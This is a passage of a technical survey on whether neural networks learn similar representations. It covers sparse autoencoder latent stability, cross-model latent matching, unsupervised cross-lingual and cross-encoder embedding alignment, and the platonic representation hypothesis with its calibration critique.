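| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |

Even at 5 million tokens, pairing latents by encoder and by decoder gave 67% of the BatchTopK latents the same partner, but this is weak evidence that the partners represent the same feature. In one moderately similar pair of ReLU latents, one responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

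The comparison may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index in both SAEs. These matches would be very unlikely if the thousands of latents were in random order, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

Paulo and Belrose found that the proportion of latents shared across seeds falls as SAEs get larger, while Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger one. Both results can hold if a larger SAE keeps the latents that fire often and adds others that fire less often and are less reproducible. Activation frequencies support this explanation. Peng and colleagues found that latents that fired often were more likely to persist, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 fired less often than the stable ones.

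Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on embeddings of different collections of text, where each text is represented by a single vector. Between 26% and 59% of the decoder directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. One comparison was between datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets that were not, so similar training text does not fully explain the overlap, although the same model produced all the embeddings.

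A feature found in small SAEs can disappear in medium-sized ones and return in the largest. Small SAEs had a latent for words that begin with "a". In medium-sized SAEs it split into latents for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", but the general latent returned in the largest SAEs. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones, the general latent no longer disappeared. Some of the instability that researchers attribute to size may therefore come from limiting active latents too strictly.

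### Training methods that raise stability

Several groups have changed SAE training to make the latents more reproducible. Marks and colleagues trained several SAEs in parallel and encouraged them to learn similar features. Later, in 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, these SAEs tie their directions to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the data.

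Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it doesn't show that a single run can be equally stable without that extra compute.

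Another option, which takes less compute, is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Fewer than 2% of the latents met the strict criterion across three seeds without the penalty, and about 35% of the latents still in use met it with the penalty.

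However, the penalty shrank about 90% of the latents to nothing, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentages did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

They also used latents' directions as steering vectors and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text changed towards the expected concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But they tested only latents with a valid automatic description, which excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary one.

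Higher stability alone does not show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Researchers could make SAEs perfectly reproducible by always using the same seed, without bringing the latents any closer to those features. Gains in stability are more informative when the latents also predict the model's behaviour better.

### Latents from different models

Cosines between directions are of little use for comparing separately trained models, because the coordinates of their residual streams need not correspond. Wang and colleagues therefore matched latents by their activity on the same text. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of the transformer Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M. For each Pythia latent, they found the most strongly correlated Mamba latent over a million tokens. They also matched Pythia's latents to those of a copy trained from another seed and to those of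 a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

| Comparison with the original Pythia SAEs | Mean correlation with best match |
|---|---|
| New SAE seed, same model | 0.81 |
| New model seed, same architecture | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the drop from a perfect correlation appears when only the SAE's seed changes. Retraining the model lowers the average correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many candidates.

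Individual latents varied widely around these averages. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95. The best matches usually responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, sometimes because the two matched latents responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 were uninterpretable. Matching latents also tended to appear at similar relative depths, so the match for a latent in Pythia's fourth layer would usually be around Mamba's eighth.

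In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether matching latents in different models are also arranged similarly. They paired latents by correlation, listed each model's decoder directions in the order of the pairs, and compared the two lists with SVCCA and RSA. The paired latents played the role that shared inputs usually play when layers are compared. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

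Some groups of related latents also had similar arrangements across models. For 24 emotion latents in two Pythia models, SVCCA similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. The result for 21 country latents in two Gemma models was less clear, at 0.39 compared with 0.17 (p = 0.07).

Lan and colleagues present the results as evidence that the feature spaces match apart from transformations such as rotation. The high SVCCA scores are evidence of a looser match, because CCA also ignores stretching. RSA compares distances, which a rotation would preserve, and its scores were much lower. The scores also cover only some of each SAE's features. The researchers removed pairs that responded to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and duplicate matches, which typically left about 20% of the pairs.

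*Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post by the independent researcher McCann (2026), makes a stronger claim about models that differ only in seed. He applied an SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to eight other copies. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would. After he fitted a rotation between the copies' activations, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. He argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones.

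The improvement suggests that the copies have similar geometry, but the post also reports cosines above 0.9 between the decoder directions of SAEs from different copies before any rotation. If the spaces differed by a random rotation, matching features should have cosines close to zero. The SAEs may have started from the same weights and kept directions close to them, in which case the high cosines would not be evidence of shared features.

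### Dictionaries trained on several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate SAEs by training one dictionary on several models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, and Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs in 2025. Lan and colleagues describe both as types of SAE that capture features shared between models. In a crosscoder for models A and B, each latent has one activation but a separate direction in each model:

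$$\mathbf{x}_A\approx\mathbf{b}_A+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A,\qquad \mathbf{x}_B\approx\mathbf{b}_B+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

The activation *f*ᵢ depends on both models' activations on the same input. If a latent's direction in B has almost no length, the latent is specific to A. A universal SAE has a harder task, because it must reconstruct the activations of all the models from latents computed from only one.

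Training one sparse autoencoder jointly on two models can make their features look more alike than they are. For example, because only a few latents can be active at once, the autoencoder might use a single latent to partly reconstruct both a fur feature in one image model and a correlated dog-body feature in the other. A shared latent is therefore evidence that two features are correlated. Researchers could check whether they are the same by testing images that show one without the other, such as fur coats and hairless dogs.

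### Other explanations for a high match score

A search through hundreds of thousands of latents will find some correlation by chance. Wang and colleagues' comparison of single units is a useful check, because a similar search found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba. The random pairings used by Lan and colleagues are a weaker check, because the latents had already been selected for responding to the same tokens. Even a rough similarity in how the two models relate words would therefore score higher than a random pairing.

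Latents can also match because both models are given the same text. Two latents that detect commas, for example, will correlate almost perfectly. Even a network with random weights may preserve enough information about the current token for an SAE to learn such a latent. Lan and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on random transformers had latents that seemed as interpretable as those from trained models, although the latents from random transformers tended to respond to single tokens.

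Two controls suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds. Lan and colleagues found very low scores between SAEs from a trained Pythia-70M and from a version with random weights, and only about 1% of pairs passed their filters. The second control is less decisive than it looks, because its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and even between trained models, only 2% to 4% of pairs from SAEs of this quality passed.

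Neither control separates out the effect of training data. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, and divide text into the same tokens. The comparison can therefore test whether networks trained on similar data learn similar features, but not whether a model trained on very different text would learn them too.

The evidence for a shared induction circuit doesn't depend on matching latents. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba texts in which token A is followed by B and later appears again, so the model should predict B. They then replaced activations along selected paths with those from a text where a different token followed the first A. Replacing the running state in layer 17 reduced B's logit the most. Working backwards, they found that a local convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, combines A and B before the information enters that state. In a transformer,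 one attention head records which token came before B, and a second uses this record to find B when A appears again.

The shared method supports universality for one simple circuit, although different components carry it out. Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the circuits are and do not know what causes Mamba's one-position delay.

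## Translating between the embedding spaces of languages and of models

Similarity scores and latent matching both require two models' activations on the same inputs. A model of English and a model of Spanish have few inputs in common, so researchers have to work out which words correspond to compare them. They first did this with a small dictionary and later without any translations.

### A linear map from English to Spanish

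A word embedding is a vector that represents a word. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained separate simple networks on English, Spanish and Czech text to predict words from their neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. In two-dimensional plots, the English and Spanish words for the numbers one to five formed similar patterns after the researchers rotated the plots by hand.

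They then fitted a linear map from English vectors to Spanish ones, using the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations from Google Translate. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and chose the Spanish word with the closest vector. With a training corpus of several billion words, the first choice was correct for 53% of test words, and the correct word was among the first five for 75%. On smaller corpora, the first choice was correct 33% of the time for Spanish and 27% for Czech. Choosing the word with the most similar spelling was correct 13% of the time for Spanish and 5% for Czech.

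This is evidence that the spaces are linearly related, but not that the map preserves distances, because it could stretch the space. The best English-to-Spanish map on the smaller corpora turned 800-dimensional vectors into 200-dimensional ones, so it must also have discarded part of the English space.

### The Procrustes solution

Xing and colleagues showed in 2015 that translation improves if the map is orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects the space and so preserves every distance. Let the columns of **X** be English vectors and the columns of **Y** the vectors of their translations. The best orthogonal map is

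$$\mathbf{W}^*=\arg\min_{\mathbf{W}^\top\mathbf{W}=\mathbf{I}}\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{V}^\top,\qquad \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top=\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{X}^\top$$

The second equation is the singular value decomposition of **YX**ᵀ, which splits the matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. The solution leaves out the stretch.

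Here is a made-up example with three words in two dimensions.

| English word | Vector | Spanish word | Vector | English vector after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | gato | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| dog | (2, −1) | perro | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| car | (−1, 0) | coche | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |

$$\mathbf{Y}\mathbf{X}^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\10&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

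Leaving out the middle matrix gives a quarter turn anticlockwise. This rotation maps "cat" and "dog" exactly onto their translations and gives "car" the right direction but the wrong length. An unrestricted linear map would also stretch the first English coordinate by 11%, which would bring "car" closer to "coche" but move the other two words away from their translations.

### Finding the map without a dictionary

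Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found the map from two unpaired sets of word vectors, trained on Wikipedia in each language. Their method has three steps:

1. In the adversarial step, they train a second network, the discriminator, to tell mapped English vectors from real Spanish ones. At the same time, they adjust the map to make the discriminator fail, while keeping it close to orthogonal. If they succeed, the two clouds of points have nearly the same shape and position.
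2. In the refinement step, they take frequent words that are each other's closest match under this map, treat them as a dictionary and apply the Procrustes solution.
3. They translate each word by finding its closest match, after correcting for hubs, which are vectors that lie close to a great many others. The corrected similarity is 2cos(**Wx**, **y**) − *r*(**Wx**) − *r*(**y**), where *r* is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

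The table shows how often the first choice among 200,000 words was correct. All three columns use the correction for hubs.

| From English to | Map fitted on 5,000 word pairs | Adversarial step only | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 77.8% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 37.2% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 23.4% | 32.5% |
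| Esperanto | 29.3% | 18.6% | 28.2% |

The method did slightly better than a map fitted on a dictionary for Spanish, French and German, but 8 to 10 points worse for Russian and Chinese. The discriminator isn't essential. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) uses a method based on optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible, and reports significantly better results than adversarial training.

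Accuracy depended heavily on the text used to train the embeddings. From English to Italian, a map fitted on a dictionary was correct 44.9% of the time with embeddings trained on general web text and 63.7% with embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the change of corpus, and suggest that words occur together in similar ways in the Wikipedias of different languages.

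### Languages and corpora that do not line up

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested the method on more languages and compared it with a Procrustes map fitted on words spelled the same in both languages.

| From English to | No dictionary | Identically spelled words | Graph difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
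| Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Greek | 0.07% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| Estonian | 0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| Finnish | 0.09% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

The last column measures how far two spaces are from being isomorphic, or identical in structure. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting graph with the graph of the words' translations. Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same links once corresponding words are paired. Only one in ten samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations met this standard, so the researchers used a graded measure:

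$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_{1i}-\lambda_{2i})^2$$

The λs are the largest eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which words are linked and how many links each has. For example, three words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, while three words all linked to one another have 3, 3 and 0, so Δ between the two graphs is 4. Across eight language pairs, translation accuracy without a dictionary fell as Δ rose, with a correlation of about −0.89.

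The near-zero scores exaggerate the difference between the spaces. Identically spelled words were enough to find a useful map for Greek, Estonian and Finnish, and about one run in ten without a dictionary did as well on these languages as on Turkish. A usable map therefore existed, but most runs failed to find it. Using 40 dimensions instead of 300 also raised accuracy to 24% for Greek and 15% for Finnish, but cut it to 50% for Spanish. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) similarly found that two languages' graphs become more alike when the embeddings have fewer dimensions.

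Even English and Spanish embeddings failed to align when the training conditions differed. Translation accuracy was close to zero when, for instance, one corpus came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. It was also zero when Søgaard and colleagues trained the English vectors to predict a word's neighbours and the Spanish vectors to predict a word from its neighbours. The Spanish vectors still did well on a test of word similarity, so poor quality does not explain the failure.

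Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, attribute much of the remaining variation to the amount of text. They trained Spanish embeddings on Wikipedia samples as small as those available for less common languages, and fitted the maps on known word pairs. With so little text, Spanish was as hard to map to English as Quechua. They scored a translation 1 if the correct word came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Spanish initially scored 0.291 higher than Basque on average, but only 0.129 higher after they controlled for factors such as corpus size, topics and word endings.

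Søgaard and colleagues had found that a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words didn't help the method that uses no dictionary. This is compatible with the result of Vulić and colleagues, because they didn't have to search for the correspondence. But more text does not remove every difference, and they accept that the type of language still matters.

### Translating between text encoders with vec2vec

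Modern embedding models, or encoders, represent a whole passage as one vector. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates between encoders without any passage that both have processed. It has an input adapter *A* and an output adapter *B* for each encoder, and a network *T* that both encoders share. These are small networks, so the translation need not be linear:

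$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad F_2=B_1\circ T\circ A_2$$

*F*₁ takes a vector from the first encoder, maps it into a shared latent space and then maps it into the second encoder's space. Four training objectives guide it:

- Adversarial loss: discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, or to tell which encoder a vector in the shared space came from.
- Reconstruction: mapping a vector into the shared space and back to its own encoder should return the original.
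- Cycle consistency: translating a vector to the other encoder and back should also return the original, so *F*₂(*F*₁(**x**)) ≈ **x**.
- Preservation of similarities: the dot products between passages should stay the same after translation.

With the adversarial loss alone, a translator could map passages about sport to plausible vectors for passages about law. Cycle consistency would not prevent this if the reverse translator undid the swap, but the last objective penalizes it. *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation with Cycle Consistency* (2019) had already combined adversarial training with cycle consistency for word vectors. In one vec2vec test, removing any one of the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the discriminators for the shared space cut accuracy from 91% to 0%.

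Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Of their encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella build on BERT, GTR on a transformer called T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. The table shows how often a translated vector was closer to the right passage's vector than to any other candidate's.

| Test passages | Candidates | Both BERT, no translation | Both BERT, vec2vec | Different types, no translation | Different types, vec2vec |
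|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 99–100% | 99–100% | 0% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 89–100% | 91–100% | 0% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 59–100% | 46–100% | 0% | 1–60% |

Successful translation between BERT-based encoders is weak evidence for universality, because their vectors could be matched without translation. These encoders may have kept some of BERT's original coordinates. The results between different types of encoders are much stronger evidence.

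The translations were far less accurate on medical records, although Jha and colleagues describe them as independent of subject matter. From Granite to GTE, accuracy was 95% on Natural Questions but 8% on medical records, even though the translations' average cosine with the correct vectors was similar (0.87 and 0.85). The lower accuracy may be partly because the medical records resemble one another.

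Translation into the text vectors of CLIP, which also learned from images, was correct at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable. With a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated encoders reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 between related ones.

### Linear maps between encoders

The flexible networks in vec2vec turn out to be unnecessary for these encoders. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained similar or better accuracy with a linear map. The method first sorts each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters. It then looks for the pairing π of clusters that best matches the cosines between clusters in one space, *Sᴬ*, with those in the other, *Sᴮ*:

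$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

Suppose there were only three clusters, about football, tennis and tax law. The two sports would be close together and equally far from tax law, so we could identify the law cluster from the cosines but couldn't tell the sports apart. Twenty clusters have 190 cosines between them, which makes such ties less likely. Dar repeats the matching 30 times to reduce the effect of errors, then describes each passage by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, an example of relative representations. This gives approximate pairs for a Procrustes fit, and the method then refines the fit repeatedly. The final map is an average of several orthogonal maps, so it is only approximately orthogonal.

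The map found the right passage among 8,192 candidates 96% to 100% of the time between different types of encoder. It used 60,000 passages, including the test passages, and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of encoders, GTR and GTE, often needed 30 clusters instead of 20 to reach this accuracy.

The geometry still differed considerably. After Dar subtracted each space's mean, the average cosine between a mapped vector and its target was 0.49 to 0.60 for different types of encoder. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, which can be enough to pick out the right passage when the other candidates are further away.

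### One rotation for images and text

In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied models that represent images and captions in one space, including CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. They subtracted each model's mean and fitted an orthogonal map between two separately trained models, using only the models' vectors for the same images. The map also brought the models' text vectors much closer together. This is surprising because images and captions occupy separate regions in each model, so a map could fit the images well and still fail on text.

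The linear identifiability theorem helps explain the result. These models score an image *x* and a caption *y* by the dot product **f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*). If two models give the same scores on a sufficiently varied set of examples, an invertible matrix **A** relates their image vectors, and its inverse transpose relates their text vectors. Because all the vectors have length 1, **A** must also be orthogonal if the examples are varied enough. An orthogonal matrix is its own inverse transpose, so the same matrix relates both the image vectors and the text vectors.

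Gupta and colleagues also prove that ideally trained models would have the same scores, up to a constant, even if their training sets differed. The proof assumes that all the training sets come from the same underlying distribution, with images and captions filtered independently. Keeping only images with well-matched captions would violate this assumption. Real models only approximate the ideal scores, since the dot product of two vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1.

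### What success without pairs adds

A map fitted on pairs shows that two spaces are related in a simple way, provided it also works on new examples. The pairs specify which points correspond. Without them, the fitting procedure must infer this from the arrangement of points in each space, so the arrangements must be distinctive as well as similar. If both sets of vectors formed perfectly round clouds, a dictionary of pairs could still identify the right rotation, but without one every rotation would fit equally well.

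Successful translation without pairs also avoids a problem with model stitching, where training on the correct labels can produce a match between unrelated representations. The procedure uses no labels, and Dar's map has little freedom to change distances. Failure without pairs is weaker evidence of whether the representations match, as the results for Greek show.

Even the methods that use no paired examples depend on similar data. Dar and Jha et al. each drew both sets of passages from the same collection, so the sets covered the same topics in similar proportions. The best results between languages came when the embeddings for both languages were trained on Wikipedia with the same algorithm, and they required plenty of text. The image-text models were also trained with the same type of objective, which rewards high dot products between matching images and captions.

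These results support the view that models trained with similar objectives on similar data learn the same geometry. They do not show that a network would learn this geometry from very different data. They also concern only each model's output vectors, not those in its earlier layers.

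## Vision and language models compared under the platonic representation hypothesis

Encoders that are easy to translate between have mostly learned from similar data with similar objectives. A vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text share neither, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence that networks learn the same things. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such models are becoming more alike as they improve.

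Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (types of data, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows of events in the world. Bansal and colleagues had already described the possibility that all successful networks represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues also propose what this common representation is.

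The hypothesis concerns the geometry of representations. If it is true, a language model's vectors for "violin" and "cello" should be about as similar to each other as a vision model's vectors for pictures of the two instruments. Two models could have matching similarities without sharing any circuits.

### Two experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They gave every model the same 1,000 photographs of places and measured mutual kNN, the average share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model could solve with a linear probe. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another.

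This comparison doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of training data. Sixty of the models were convolutional networks trained on dozens of different datasets, many of them synthetic, while the 17 vision transformers were trained on large collections of real pictures. The weaker models' representations may differ partly because their training pictures had less in common.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, which can't take the same inputs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

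1. They gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, and recorded the activations in every layer. For the language model, they averaged the activations over the caption's tokens.
2. For each pair of layers, they found every picture's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and every caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions.
3. They calculated mutual kNN for each pair of layers and reported the highest score.

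The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. Better vision models also had representations more similar to those of the language models. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, were closer to the language models than other vision models were, but fine-tuning them to classify pictures reduced this similarity. Language models with representations more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

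The highest score was only 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Randomly chosen neighbours would share about 0.1 of the ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same modality. The paper argues that CKA is too strict for this purpose because it also compares the similarities of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When CKA was restricted to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as the number of neighbours fell. This is a reasonable argument for a local measure, but the measure was chosen after a weak result, so the experiment needs confirmation with other measures and data.

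### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why larger and more capable models might become more alike:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to tell cats from cars can rely on wheels, but this won't help it to tell cats from dogs.
- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may each settle for a different approximation.
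- Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones. This could prevent a large model from using its extra capacity to fit the data in some complicated way of its own.

None of these hypotheses about training guarantees convergence. The first concerns which representations are good enough, but several very different ones may qualify. Nielsen and colleagues' constructions, for example, give nearly the same predictions with very different geometry. The second assumes that models with different objectives have similar best representations.

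### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which models of different modalities would learn exactly the same geometry. The world is a sequence of discrete events. A contrastive learner, a model that learns by comparing pairs of observations, has to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated times. The quantity it needs is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

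$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair of observations consists of *a* and *b*. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of events, and 3% of nearby pairs have red first and orange second. If the two colours were independent, only 1% of pairs would, so their PMI is log(3%/1%) = log 3, or about 1.1.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best solution makes the dot product of two vectors equal to the PMI of the observations, plus a constant. The argument then assumes that each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. Pictures therefore co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do captions. If **f** is the vision model and **g** the language model, *x* and *y* are the picture and caption of an event *z*, and *c* and *c*′ are constants, this gives

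$$\mathbf{f}(x_a)\cdot\mathbf{f}(x_b)-c=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\mathbf{g}(y_a)\cdot\mathbf{g}(y_b)-c'$$

The two models would give every pair of events the same similarity, up to constants. CKA and mutual kNN between them would both be 1, because the constants don't affect either measure.

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption. If a language had a single word for red and orange, its texts would not show how often one colour appears near the other, and a model trained on them could not learn the PMI of 1.1. Real captions leave out far more information than the difference between two colours.

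The result also requires that dot products can reproduce the PMI values exactly. Huh and colleagues prove that this is possible if the world is smooth enough, a condition they call somewhat strict. The argument is about contrastive learners, but the language models in the experiment learned to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive models also learn co-occurrence.

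*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* includes a test on real data, which calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of colours from pixels no more than four apart in small photographs. The test compared the resulting arrangement of colours with that of 20 colour words in two versions of RoBERTa, a language model. Both arrangements roughly matched human colour perception. But colours are a favourable case, because simple words correspond fairly well to what a camera records.

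### Limits in the original paper

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot converge completely if their data contain different information. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience of watching one, and it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement is limited by the information the modalities share and the capacity of the models. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed captions at different lengths. Language models agreed more with the vision models when given longer captions.

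*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also predicts less convergence among specialised systems. A model that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little need for the same representations. The paper reports that robotics, where data are scarce and expensive, had not yet shown the same level of convergence.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also raises the concern that researchers often want AI systems to think like humans and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. These shared preferences could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from convergence on reality, since all the models came from the same research community.

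### Width, depth and calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the convergence reported with global measures such as CKA comes from how researchers calculate the scores. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width and depth can each raise a score even when two representations are unrelated.

A rough calculation shows the effect of width. Suppose that two layers have *d* units each and that all their activations on *n* inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each dot product between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is a sum of *n* random terms, so its square averages *n*. There are *d*² such pairs, so the numerator of CKA averages *nd*². The denominator is about *n*²*d* + *nd*², which gives

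$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{n+d}$$

When *d* is much smaller than *n*, this is approximately *d*/*n*, the order that Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.43 for 768 units and 0.80 for 4,096 units. Real activations usually vary mostly along a few directions, so their baselines should be lower. The baseline rises with width because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. If all the inputs are at right angles in both layers, the layers have the same geometry even if they are unrelated.

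Mutual kNN averages *k*/(*n* − 1) for unrelated representations of any width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth affects both measures if researchers report only the best pair of layers. Two models with 12 layers have 144 pairs, while a model with 24 layers and one with 80 have 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues prove that if *M* is the number of pairs, then for unrelated representations

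$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, and *C* is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than *M*, but it still grows with depth.

Their correction, called null calibration, uses shuffled data to estimate how high the score would be by chance:

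1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Calculate all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for example 200.
5. Combine these results with *T* and find the threshold τ, the value that 95% of the combined list does not exceed.
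6. Rescale the original score as

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For instance, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 drops to 0.2, while a mutual kNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only drops to 0.14. The shuffled data must go through the same search for the best layers as the real data. In simulations with random layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still inflated the results.

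Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions using 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The table shows the correlation between each score and the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
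| CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry. They also tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to small distances, and found no agreement after calibration. The models therefore seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Results for video and text were similar, although mutual kNN rose clearly with language ability only for the larger video models.

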